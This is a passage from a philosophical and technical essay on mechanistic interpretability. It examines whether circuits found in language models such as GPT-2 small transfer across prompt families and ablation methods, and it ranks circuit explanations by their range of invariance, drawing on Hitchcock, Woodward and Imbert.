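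One GPT-2 head that moves the recipient's name to the output appears in both clusters but receives different signals in each. In a prompt where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives something away, four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair. When the recipient is named first, that cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive, not conclusive.

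They compared circuits by their overlap, without testing whether one circuit works on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues did test this for GPT-2 small. When they ablated edges directly instead of estimating their effects, the giver-first circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on recipient-first ones, while the recipient-first circuit scored 0.87 on its own and 0.54 on giver-first ones. With a threshold of 0.8, the giver-first circuit's range contains the recipient-first circuit's. Two mechanisms can therefore produce nested ranges, because one circuit may contain the edges that both mechanisms use.

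Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also found a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They report that different sentence templates activate different circuits on all three tasks they examined. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fall into two groups whose circuits have almost no edges in common. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers every phrasing.

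Other results are less discouraging. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the instructions given to models that rate or classify text changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did. Also renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a circuit for subject-verb agreement generalized to other templates and to natural sentences. It also withstood five of six alterations to one template, scoring 81 to 88 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on the unaltered version. The exception was an adverb placed just before the verb.

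The studies broadly agree that rewording a prompt usually matters less than changing its format or the position of the relevant item, though Pythia-160M's sensitivity to wording is a counterexample. Some results also hold in only one direction. In the agreement study, activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a different asymmetry. Models that did not use their numeral circuit on problems written in words almost always failed to generalize to those problems, while models that did use it sometimes failed anyway. That result concerns whether the model answers correctly, whereas transfer tests measure whether a circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Where Llama solves both kinds of sum, its circuits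 transfer well, with the numeral circuit scoring 1.00 on sums in words and the circuit for sums in words scoring 0.90 on numerals.

Much of this evidence is overlap between circuits, which isn't the same as having the same range. Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Rai and colleagues' results support that conclusion, since the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

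### Different mechanisms or missing parts

A circuit may fail on new prompts because the model uses a different mechanism for them, or because the model uses the same mechanism and the search found only part of it.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how easily a search can suggest differences that aren't there. Their models had to repeat the word that had earlier followed the same five words, and the prompts differed only in how common their words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared 37 per cent of their combined edges, while circuits from separate samples of the same frequency shared 38 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from the search.

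The circuits also worked largely alike. Edges that the search had selected for only one frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between prompts of different frequency in the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activations at least 94 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that a model often has several routes to the same result. A search for a small circuit has to keep only some of them, and slight differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps.

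They did find one-way transfer. In the largest model, circuits for rare words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 72 per cent on rare ones. They attribute the difference to size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. Size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who gave every circuit for a given model the same share of that model's edges.

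To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair, depending on the first token. In six of the models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for one rule were 99.9 per cent accurate on that rule but only 58 per cent accurate on the other, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

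Names and letters fall between these cases. The evidence for different mechanisms is that the failure occurs in both directions in all three models, and that in GPT-2 small it persists when researchers ablate each edge directly. Rai and colleagues also grouped prompts by which edges scored highly on each, without using the family labels, and in all three models the groups separated names from letters completely. But this grouping uses the same kind of edge scores as the search, so it is not independent confirmation.

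There is also good evidence that the search misses better circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on giver-first prompts scores 0.89 on prompts with the extra sentence, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.56. The giver-first circuit also beats the general name circuit on names, by 0.85 to 0.73, and on letters, by 0.77 to 0.56. Although it was found on prompts with ordinary names, it scores only 0.06 below the letter circuit on letters. Much of the general name circuit's failure on letters therefore seems to reflect a poor choice of edges. Name order may also play a part, because the example letter prompt given by Rai and colleagues puts the giver first.

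The noise floor allows for chance in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits from two halves of the same family share only 58 per cent of their combined edges. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the circuits share 30 to 48 per cent, far more than the 3 per cent expected of random circuits. Repeating the search on several samples of prompts and keeping the edges that most searches select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, would show how many of the seven failures remain.

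A circuit that succeeds on both families wouldn't prove there is one mechanism either, since it could combine the edges of two mechanisms. But if the failures come from missing edges, a better search could find one circuit that holds on both names and letters. The two original circuits would still be incomparable, but a researcher would no longer have to choose between them.

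## Circuits tested with different interventions

Rai and colleagues varied the prompts but kept the ablation method fixed. Other researchers use different ablation methods. If one validates a circuit by replacing everything outside it with zeros, and another validates a rival circuit by using averages instead, we can't rank the two circuits until we know what each test shows and whether a circuit that passes one must also pass the other.

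### What each kind of ablation tests

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two are the same. Among other things, the studies differ in the value that replaces an activation and in the part of the network that receives it.

When GPT-2 small processes the sentence about Mary and John, a component outside the circuit may carry information about the names, as well as about grammar, positions in the sentence, or the fact that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes all of this. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts, which removes the information that varies across the prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other prompt, which removes the original names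 and supplies different ones.

| Replacement | What the rest of the network still supplies | What-if question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What if the rest of the network had no output? |
| Mean over similar prompts | Whatever those prompts share | What if the rest had its typical output for prompts like this? |
| Mean over ordinary text | Whatever most text shares | What if the rest had its typical output for any text? |
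| Value from a paired prompt | Whatever the two prompts share, plus details of the second | What if the rest were processing the second prompt? |

Researchers have also tried other values, such as random noise or the constant that harms the model's predictions least. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists using this constant as "optimal ablation".

Interventions differ in which part of the network they change. Node ablation changes a component's output for every later component, while edge ablation changes it for only one recipient. Branch ablation is even more selective because it changes the signal along a single path from input to output, so a component can keep its original activation on one path and have a replacement on another. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can rarely test them all.

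Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether a model's behaviour would survive all the changes that should be harmless if an explanation of its circuit is correct. It tests the account of what each part of the circuit does as well as the choice of parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) divide it into two conditions in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. First, any two values that mean the same thing according to the explanation must be interchangeable. If a component supposedly detects even numbers, replacing its value on 4 with its value on 10 should not affect the output. Second, if the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its value with any other value it takes on ordinary text should not affect the output either.

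### How much the choice changes the score

Miller and colleagues began with the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Wang's team found that the circuit preserves 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. They did not subtract the empty circuit's score. They ablated nodes by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three different names, and left each node intact only at the token positions where the circuit includes it.

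Miller and colleagues used the same circuit and measure throughout and varied the rest. Scores ranged from below 0, where the ablated model preferred the wrong name, to above 100 per cent. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Single-prompt values gave lower scores than averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score. Edge ablation at the specified positions best matches the circuit as Wang's team described it, and its median score was well over 100 per cent.

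The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100 per cent if we average first. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75 and 300, which average 187.5 per cent. On real prompts, a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

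Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the method. One came from a model that had to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With averages in place of all its activations, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, and neither was the circuit, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer. (The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the result doesn't refute them.)

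The clearest case is a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program instead of training it, so they knew how it worked. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of x's so far. One edge supplies only information about position, which is the same for every string. A circuit can omit this edge and still pass under resampling, which leaves the information intact, but not under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, so three search methods seemed to miss part of it. All three had perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

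Miller and colleagues conclude that we can't define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation. They recommend replacing activations with zeros if a researcher wants the circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and with averages if the researcher takes that for granted.

Hitchcock and Woodward compare generalizations that purport to explain the same outcome, so neither circuit could be deeper if the two researchers were explaining different things. Both researchers measure the same outcome, the difference between the logits of two names. Their tests differ in how much the rest of the network supports the circuit, which is more like a background condition. The circuits are therefore rivals, and we can compare their ranges once someone has run both tests on both of them.

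### Pairs of prompts and interventions

Hitchcock and Woodward's plant example shows why a range of invariance should include how the intervention is made. The rule for the plant's height holds if someone adds three extra litres of water over the season but fails if they add all three on the last day, so a list of amounts of water can't describe the rule's range.

"Remove the contribution of everything outside the circuit" is incomplete in the same way, since one can do this with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. We can therefore define the inclusion order for circuits as follows. Circuit C ranks at least as high as circuit D if and only if, for every prompt family p and every intervention i,

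D passes on p under i ⇒ C passes on p under i

It ranks strictly higher if it also passes on some pair where D fails. Suppose that two circuits of the same size, A and B, have these results:

| Prompt family | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A and B pass | only B passes |
| Letters | only A passes | neither passes |

A researcher who intervenes only with averages finds that circuit A holds on both name and letter prompts, while circuit B holds only on name prompts, so she ranks A higher. A colleague who tests only name prompts finds that B holds under both interventions and A under only one, so he ranks B higher. Both are right about the tests they ran, but across all four pairs of prompt type and intervention, neither circuit's range contains the other's.

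Reporting the two coordinates separately is also not enough. A third circuit might pass only on names with zeros and on letters with averages. Its summary would list both prompt families and both interventions, as would the summary of a circuit that passes all four tests.

The extra coordinate also makes nesting less likely. With five prompt families and one intervention, the coin-flip model used earlier gives a 44 per cent chance that one range contains the other. With three interventions there are 15 combinations of prompt family and intervention, and the chance falls to 3 per cent. This calculation assumes the 15 results are independent, which they won't be if passing one test guarantees passing another.

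Circuit size also matters, because ranking by range alone would always favour the full network, which has nothing left to ablate and so passes every test. In the compiled model, the circuit with the position edge passes under both zeros and resampling, so it outranks the circuit without that edge, but it is also larger. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports something similar. Among circuits selected using values from corrupted prompts, those that also withstood other kinds of ablation generally kept most of the network. Results for smaller circuits varied a great deal. For example, when ablated values were replaced with averages, circuits for completing the documentation of a Python function scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

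### Which tests imply which others

Some implications follow from the definitions, provided that passing means reproducing the behaviour under every replacement the test allows:

- A circuit that tolerates values from every prompt in a large set also tolerates values from every prompt in a smaller set inside it.
- An explanation that passes causal scrubbing meets each of its two conditions, though it could meet either one without the other.
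- A circuit that tolerates any assignment of replacement prompts to the paths outside it also passes edge resampling, in which all the paths through an excluded edge get their values from the same prompt.

These implications don't hold for averages, which researchers usually report. If a circuit scores 1 with each of nine replacement prompts and 0 with a tenth, it averages 0.9 over all ten but fails on the smaller set that contains only the tenth.

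Gao and colleagues call mean ablation a strictly weaker version of the second condition of causal scrubbing, and in early experiments they found that condition much harder to satisfy. They are right if the output depends linearly on the replaced activations. The output with the average activation is then the average of the outputs with the individual values, so if all of those outputs are close enough to the full model's, their average is too. Even in the linear case, a close average does not imply that the individual outputs are close. For example, logit differences of 1 and 7 average to 4, which could match the full model exactly although neither value is close to it.

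But networks aren't linear. Suppose an activation is always 1 or −1, and a later component responds only to values near 0. The circuit could then pass with either 1 or −1 and fail with their average, 0. So the implication isn't strictly valid, though it may be a good guide in practice.

Passing a test that uses values from a paired prompt guarantees much less. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code. In one task, the model must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or with "+=" if it is a string. The model first copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the set, then uses that copy to find the place and retrieve the type. The two prompts in each pair use the same name and differ only in the type, so patching between them leaves the name in place everywhere, and a circuit that omits the copying step can still pass. Replacing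 the values with their averages over ordinary text removes the name and exposes the omission. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores by patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, which is one reason they chose mean ablation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested 75 circuits in larger models. They selected the circuits with paired values, and with those values the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 42 to 96 per cent across models. With averages over the corrupted prompts, accuracy fell to between 14 and 68 per cent. With zeros, it was below 0.4 per cent in the three largest models.

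Passing with zeros doesn't guarantee passing with resampling, even though zeros give the circuit no outside help. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5, with 4 from the circuit and 1 from a component outside it. With zeros, the circuit keeps 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the names swapped, the outside component contributes −1, which leaves 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. The compiled model shows that passing with resampling doesn't guarantee passing with zeros either.

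Success under node ablation also does not generally imply success under edge ablation, or the reverse. When an experimenter ablates the nodes outside a circuit, every connection among the circuit's own nodes stays intact, including those that the circuit leaves out. This should make the test easier, and it did for Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their largest model, the edges common to all conditions gave 12 per cent accuracy alone and 97 per cent when all other edges from the same components stayed intact. But Miller and colleagues found lower scores when ablating nodes than when ablating edges.

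Extra connections can worsen a circuit's performance as well as improve it. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference, B subtracts 3 whenever it receives A's signal, and C adds 3, for a total of 3. One circuit includes the edges from A and B to the output but omits C and the edge from A to B. Under edge ablation with zeros, B never receives A's signal, and the total is still 3. If the experimenter ablates only C, B cancels A's contribution and the total is 0.

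### How often rankings change

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the intervention affects which of two circuits looks better. They started from published circuits for four tasks and made many variants by swapping some components for others, so that the variants they compared were the same size. For each variant, they measured how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's under resampling, averages and zeros. As a yardstick, they used a separate set of prompts and measured how often the variant gave the full model's answer under resampling. (For Greater-Than, in which the model completes a later year, they counted valid answers instead.) The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the first score favoured the variant that did worse on the yardstick:

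| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring completion | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym completion | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

Because the yardstick itself uses resampling, a high figure for zeros shows that zeros and resampling disagree, but not which of them is right. The resampling column shows how much disagreement comes from changing only the measure and the prompts. On Greater-Than, averages add about 2 points to this and zeros add 49. A ranking made with zeros on that task predicts performance under resampling no better than chance, and in the misranked pairs the favoured variant did worse on the yardstick by 26 percentage points on average.

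No intervention was the most disruptive for every task. Intervening with averages changed more rankings than intervening with zeros for indirect object identification, but fewer for the other three tasks. A reversal between two interventions rules out any ranking that holds at every tolerance.

Rankings made with different prompts can depend on the intervention too. Bayat Makou and colleagues also extracted circuits on very rare words. Under resampling in one model, Pythia-160M, these circuits and the circuits for more common words worked almost as well on each other's prompts. With averages, the circuits for more common words still did well on very rare words, but the circuits for very rare words no longer did well on more common ones.

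*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way of finding backup attention heads, which compensate when a researcher ablates other heads. Its ranking of the heads in GPT-2 small stayed stable whether heads were ablated with zeros, averages, sampled values or random noise. This result covers one model on one task, so it shows only that rankings don't always depend on the intervention.

Researchers have started to report several tests together. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that gives each circuit six diagnostics instead of a single score. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures fixed sets of heads under several replacements without assuming that one circuit is right for every replacement. Researchers can use results like these to compare ranges of invariance, as long as the results aren't averaged first.

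### Activations that the network never produces

Many researchers would exclude some of these interventions. Setting a component to zero can push later components into states they never reach on any text, and their behavior in those states may reveal little about how the model normally works. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse of their circuits under zero ablation to unnatural activations.

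Geng and colleagues argue that ablation can give a circuit a high score for handling unusual inputs instead of for matching the model. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 persistent misrankings reversed. These cases were selected, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it is good evidence that the altered signals contribute to it.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against a similar charge. They argue that if the components outside a circuit are irrelevant, strange values there can't matter. If they aren't, strange values should harm performance much more often than they help, so the circuit's score will probably be too low, not too high. This is a reasonable defence of a single score, but it works less well for comparisons. If strange values harm one circuit more than another, the ranking can be wrong even though both scores are too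 low. Replacements also sometimes help, as *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found when a set of heads scored well under zero ablation because the zeros removed other heads that interfere with the task.

The reply to the whole objection is that explanation also concerns hypothetical changes. The case of watering a plant on the last day of the season limits the rule about its height, even if nobody has ever watered it then. Similarly, nobody will ever type most of the prompts on which a circuit might be tested. So a state can't be excluded merely because it never occurs.

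A better argument for exclusion starts from the high-pressure hose, which waters the plant but also damages it. If the variable is the activation itself, zeroing it is a proper intervention. But if the claim is that the circuit doesn't need information about the prompt from the rest of the network, zeroing removes that information and may also disrupt the circuit's components by giving them abnormal inputs, much as the hose damages the plant.

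Hitchcock and Woodward think it matters little how we classify such cases, and that seems right for a single rule. But when we compare two circuits, the classification can decide the ranking, because two ranges that don't nest may nest once we remove zeros from the list of interventions.

Their requirement that a generalization hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values suggests a compromise. A circuit that fails when one name in the prompt changes may not explain anything. If it fails only when activations are set to zero, it can still explain the behaviour, but over a narrower range than a circuit that passes both tests.

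The dispute doesn't always affect the ranking. A test that every circuit fails is in no circuit's range, so removing it doesn't change the inclusion order. At a standard of 80 per cent, every circuit fails edge-level zero ablation in the three largest Pythia models. But on Greater-Than, zero ablation favours some circuits over others, and a researcher who leaves it out is in effect giving priority to changes that keep the network close to its normal operation. She can defend that choice if she wants to know how the circuit works while the rest of the model runs normally, but not if she wants to know whether the circuit could do the task alone.

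## Whether combining two ranges makes a deeper explanation

When neither of two explanations ranks above the other, we can look for a third whose range contains both of theirs. A trivial one always exists. Suppose one circuit holds on names and another holds on letters. A researcher can then propose that the model uses the first on names and the second on letters. This joint account holds wherever either circuit does, so the inclusion order ranks it above both. If that made it deeper, we could deepen any two explanations just by writing them down together.

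### Newton's laws and a pointless conjunction

Hitchcock and Woodward compare two ways of covering more cases than Galileo's law of fall does. One is to conjoin it with the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The conjunction applies to gases as well as falling objects. But it is no better than Galileo's law alone at explaining why a stone took three seconds to land, because the time does not depend on any of the quantities in the gas law.

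The other way is to use Newton's laws. If the drop h is short compared with the planet's radius R, and we ignore air resistance, they imply

time = √(2hR² / GM)

where M is the planet's mass and G is a constant. A ball dropped from 4.9 metres lands after 1 second on earth, as Galileo's law also predicts, and after about 1.6 seconds on Mars, where Galileo's law with its usual constant is wrong. So we can use Newton's laws to work out where Galileo's law holds, where it fails and by how much.

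We can deduce Galileo's law exactly from the conjunction and approximately from Newton's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that explanations are deductions from laws, saw that they had no way to count only the deduction from Newton's laws as an explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward answer that an intervention on the earth's mass or radius would make Galileo's law false, and Newton's laws imply what would replace it. No intervention on a variable in the conjunction would make Galileo's law false.

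Writing the missing conditions into Galileo's law doesn't help either. We can't use "On a planet with the earth's mass and radius, objects fall as Galileo's law predicts" to work out what would happen if the earth were heavier, even if the statement has no exceptions. For that, the conditions have to become variables. Hitchcock and Woodward's other example is the Hardy-Weinberg law, which predicts how common each combination of genes will be in a population that mates at random and meets several other conditions. If 60 per cent of the copies of a gene are of type A and the rest are of type B, the law implies that 48 per cent of individuals have one of each. A standard extension multiplies this figure by 1 − F, where F measures inbreeding. When F is 0, the extension gives the same result as the original law, and when F is 0.25, the figure falls to 36 per cent.

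Their modified version of Galileo's law, which is right only at a handful of chosen heights, shows another way to get a range that isn't worth having. Its formula is:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

Suppose the chosen heights, h₀ to hₙ, are 5, 10 and 20 metres, and a is 4.9. For a drop of 10 metres, the artificial law correctly gives 1.4 seconds. For 6 metres it gives 3.6 seconds, but the correct time is 1.1 seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward compare the law to a broken watch that is exactly right twice a day.

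Their neighbourhood requirement excludes this law. It would also exclude a joint account of a language model if that account were patched together from single prompts. But it allows the joint account of names and letters, because each half of that account covers a whole prompt family. Replacing "Mary" with "Susan", for example, keeps the prompt within the range.

### One circuit for two tasks

Circuit researchers can produce a joint account without meaning to. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to carry out in different ways. Of their 600 prompts, half were sums such as "10 + 50 =" and half were entity-binding prompts with two objects in two boxes. They searched for one circuit on the mixture and one on each task alone, keeping 5 per cent of the model's edges each time. The faithfulness scores were:

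| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, while the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. With a required score of 0.6, the mixed circuit's range contains the ranges of both single-task circuits. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude she had found one mechanism for both tasks.

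The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it contains two mechanisms rather than a new one common to both tasks. Of these edges, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. If the search had found a new common mechanism, we might expect more edges that appear in neither single-task circuit. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on addition. A circuit with 5 per cent of the network's edges apparently has more than addition needs, which would explain how it can hold both mechanisms.

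Two circuits can have different edges and still work in the same way, so this isn't proof that the mechanisms differ. The failures on the other task are better evidence. A more direct check would be to remove the edges that came only from the addition circuit and see whether accuracy drops on addition but not on entity binding.

The result holds for more than one pair of tasks and more than one way of scoring edges. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues ablated each edge directly and found that the sequence completion circuit scored −0.15 on indirect object identification, while the indirect object identification circuit scored 0.14 on sequence completion. The circuit from an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.46 on sequence completion and 0.84 on indirect object identification. An unequal mix can also work. With their usual search method, a dataset with only 30 per cent indirect-object prompts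 gave a circuit that scored 88 per cent as well on that task as the task's own circuit.

In one exception, Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment on addition and entity binding with a cruder search, and the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. They conclude only that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the faithfulness score.

### Imbert's objection

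The mixed circuit illustrates a general worry about ranking explanations by range. Imbert (2013) argues in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* that widening a range can mean adding facts that are irrelevant to what we wanted to explain. His example is Kepler's law of areas, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation of why a planet sweeps out area at a constant rate uses Newton's second law in full. The rate is proportional to the planet's angular momentum, which changes only if a force has a turning effect about the sun. Gravity pulls straight towards the sun, so it has no turning effect. With the same equations, an astronomer can also calculate how the rate would change if a sideways force acted on the planet.

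The other explanation comes from Newton's geometrical proof. Suppose a planet moves from A to B in a short time. With no force acting, it would then move the same distance again in a straight line, to c. The triangles that these two steps make with the sun, S, have equal areas because they have equal bases on one line and the same apex. The sun's pull at B shifts the planet's endpoint from c to C, parallel to SB. Triangles SBc and SBC share the base SB and have the same height, so their areas are also equal. The strength of the pull changes the distance from c to C but not the area.

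Neither range contains the other. The first explanation also covers sideways forces, and the second shows that the law of areas would still hold even if forces changed a planet's momentum by different amounts than Newton's second law implies. Imbert thinks the two should still be ranked, and argues that the second is better because it omits a quantity that makes no difference. He would rank explanations by "strict invariance", the range of circumstances in which an explanation shows that the fact in question would still hold. Removing irrelevant premises widens that range.

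This objection applies with some force to the mixed circuit. 57 per cent of the circuit's edges come from outside the addition circuit, and many of them probably have nothing to do with why Llama answers "60" to "10 + 50 =".

One reply is that relevance depends on the question. Imbert restricts his argument to explanations of individual facts, and he grants that explanations with a wide range in Woodward's sense are more useful for control. The entity-binding edges are irrelevant if we are explaining one sum, but we need them to explain why the model relies on some edges for sums and others for boxes. Imbert's criterion would also leave some explanations incomparable, since he expects it to give only a partial order. He also concedes that it can't be used alone, because the best explanation of any fact would then be the fact itself.

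A better reply is that a good wide account lets us discard what a particular case doesn't need. If we put the earth's mass and radius into Newton's formula, we get Galileo's law, with nothing about Mars left in it. We can't do the same with the mixed circuit, because it doesn't specify which edges to drop for a sum. This suggests what the mixed circuit lacks, but it doesn't fully answer Imbert, who could point out that the first explanation of the law of areas still includes an irrelevant quantity after we fill in the details of the earth's orbit.

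### Sorting prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to group the prompts first and then search for a circuit in each group. They score every edge on every prompt, and for each prompt keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score. They then compress each set into 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm, which has no access to the task labels, groups prompts with similar numbers.

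This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the algorithm divided the prompts into seven groups. The circuits from the sequence-completion groups scored close to zero on almost all indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random instead, each circuit was faithful to both tasks, as in the original mixture.

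The results were weaker within a single task. The method did best on the seven pairs of prompt families in which each family's circuit had failed on the other family. It kept the two families largely apart in all seven pairs. The resulting circuits clearly specialized in different families in four pairs and did so more faintly in a fifth. Random splits produced such specialization in two. For the other pairs of families, the method's groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups by hand, because their automatic rule typically divided two or three families into ten groups.

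Even a perfect sorting would give us two circuits and a list of the prompts that go with each, but we would still not know what the prompts on each list have in common. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

### What decides between two mechanisms

These cases suggest a condition for combining mechanisms that operate in different circumstances. The combined account is deeper than an account of either mechanism only if it identifies the variable that determines which one operates and correctly predicts what happens when that variable changes.

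The second half of the condition matters because it's easy to find a label that varies with the deciding variable. Someone could list the right version of Galileo's law for each planet and call the planet's name the variable. The list gives correct answers for earth and Mars. But if the earth's mass doubled while its radius stayed the same, the ball dropped from 4.9 metres would land after 0.7 seconds, and the list would still give 1 second. To find out whether a supposed variable is only a label, we have to vary it separately from the things that normally change with it.

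Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, formally define a combined account, which assigns each input to one of several simple models of what the network is doing. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. In an invented example, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. If true, that account would meet the condition, because it implies that raising X from 3 to 4 changes the order of the steps.

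In their experiments, though, Pîslar and colleagues assign inputs to each simple model by a greedy search for the largest set it fits. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination covered 88 per cent of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while each of its parts covered less than half. The combination is a more accurate record of which model fits where, but it is closer to the list of planets than to Newton's laws until someone finds what the inputs in each set share.

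*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a study of entity binding, gets much further. It examines how models answer questions about long lists, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and identifies three mechanisms. A model can look up an answer by its position in the list, by the word it is paired with, or by a direct pointer to the answer itself.

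To separate them, they ran a model on a second prompt and copied its activation at the last token into the run on the first. In their example, the first prompt asks what Tim loves. In the second list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. After the copying, the positional mechanism favours "jam", the second drink or food in the first list. The mechanism based on paired words favours "ale", which goes with Ann there, and the pointer favours "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's preference for each entry i with a single formula:

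score of i = positional term + (word weight if i = l) + (pointer weight if i = r)

Here l and r are the entries that the paired word and the pointer pick out. The positional term is a bell curve centered on the entry that position picks out, and it is wider for entries in the middle of the list. On lists of 20 entries in one small model, the predicted probabilities matched the model's with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. An account with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, slightly worse than one that treats every entry as equally likely.

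The mixture depends on the entry's place in the list and on whether the question is about the first or last item in the entry. Position dominates at the beginning and end of the list but accounts for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms dominate. Which of those two matters more depends on the item the question is about. Removing the paired-word term lowers the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when the question is about the last item, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it is about the first.

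This account largely meets the condition, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied where each mechanism pointed and tested the formula on combinations they hadn't used to fit it. It also shows that a deciding variable can shift the balance between mechanisms gradually instead of switching from one to another. However, they fitted the word and pointer weights separately for each place in the list, so the formula provides no weights for the thirtieth entry of a longer list. Adding thousands of words of filler also changed the mixture. And the account doesn't obviously explain why Llama's circuits for the first and last positions in Rai and colleagues' lists of eight failed on each other's prompts. If position dominates at both ends, we might expect those circuits to be similar.

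The condition doesn't apply when there is only one mechanism. If a better search found a circuit that handled names and letters in the same way, there would be no switch to identify, and the circuit could still be deeper. The researcher would instead have to show that the mechanism is the same for both, for example by exchanging the corresponding activations between name prompts and letter prompts.

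### An experiment on names and letters

The two prompt families for indirect object identification differ in more than one respect. One has first names, and the other has letters that always follow the word "Person". Either difference could decide which circuit works. A researcher could separate them by adding two new families, "Person Mary and Person John" and plain "X and Y", while keeping the order of giver and recipient the same throughout. If GPT-2 small is accurate on all four, the two hypotheses predict that different circuits will be the more faithful:

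| Prompt family | If the kind of label decides | If the word "Person" decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | name circuit | name circuit |
| Person Mary and Person John | name circuit | letter circuit |
| X and Y | letter circuit | name circuit |
| Person X and Person Y | letter circuit | letter circuit |

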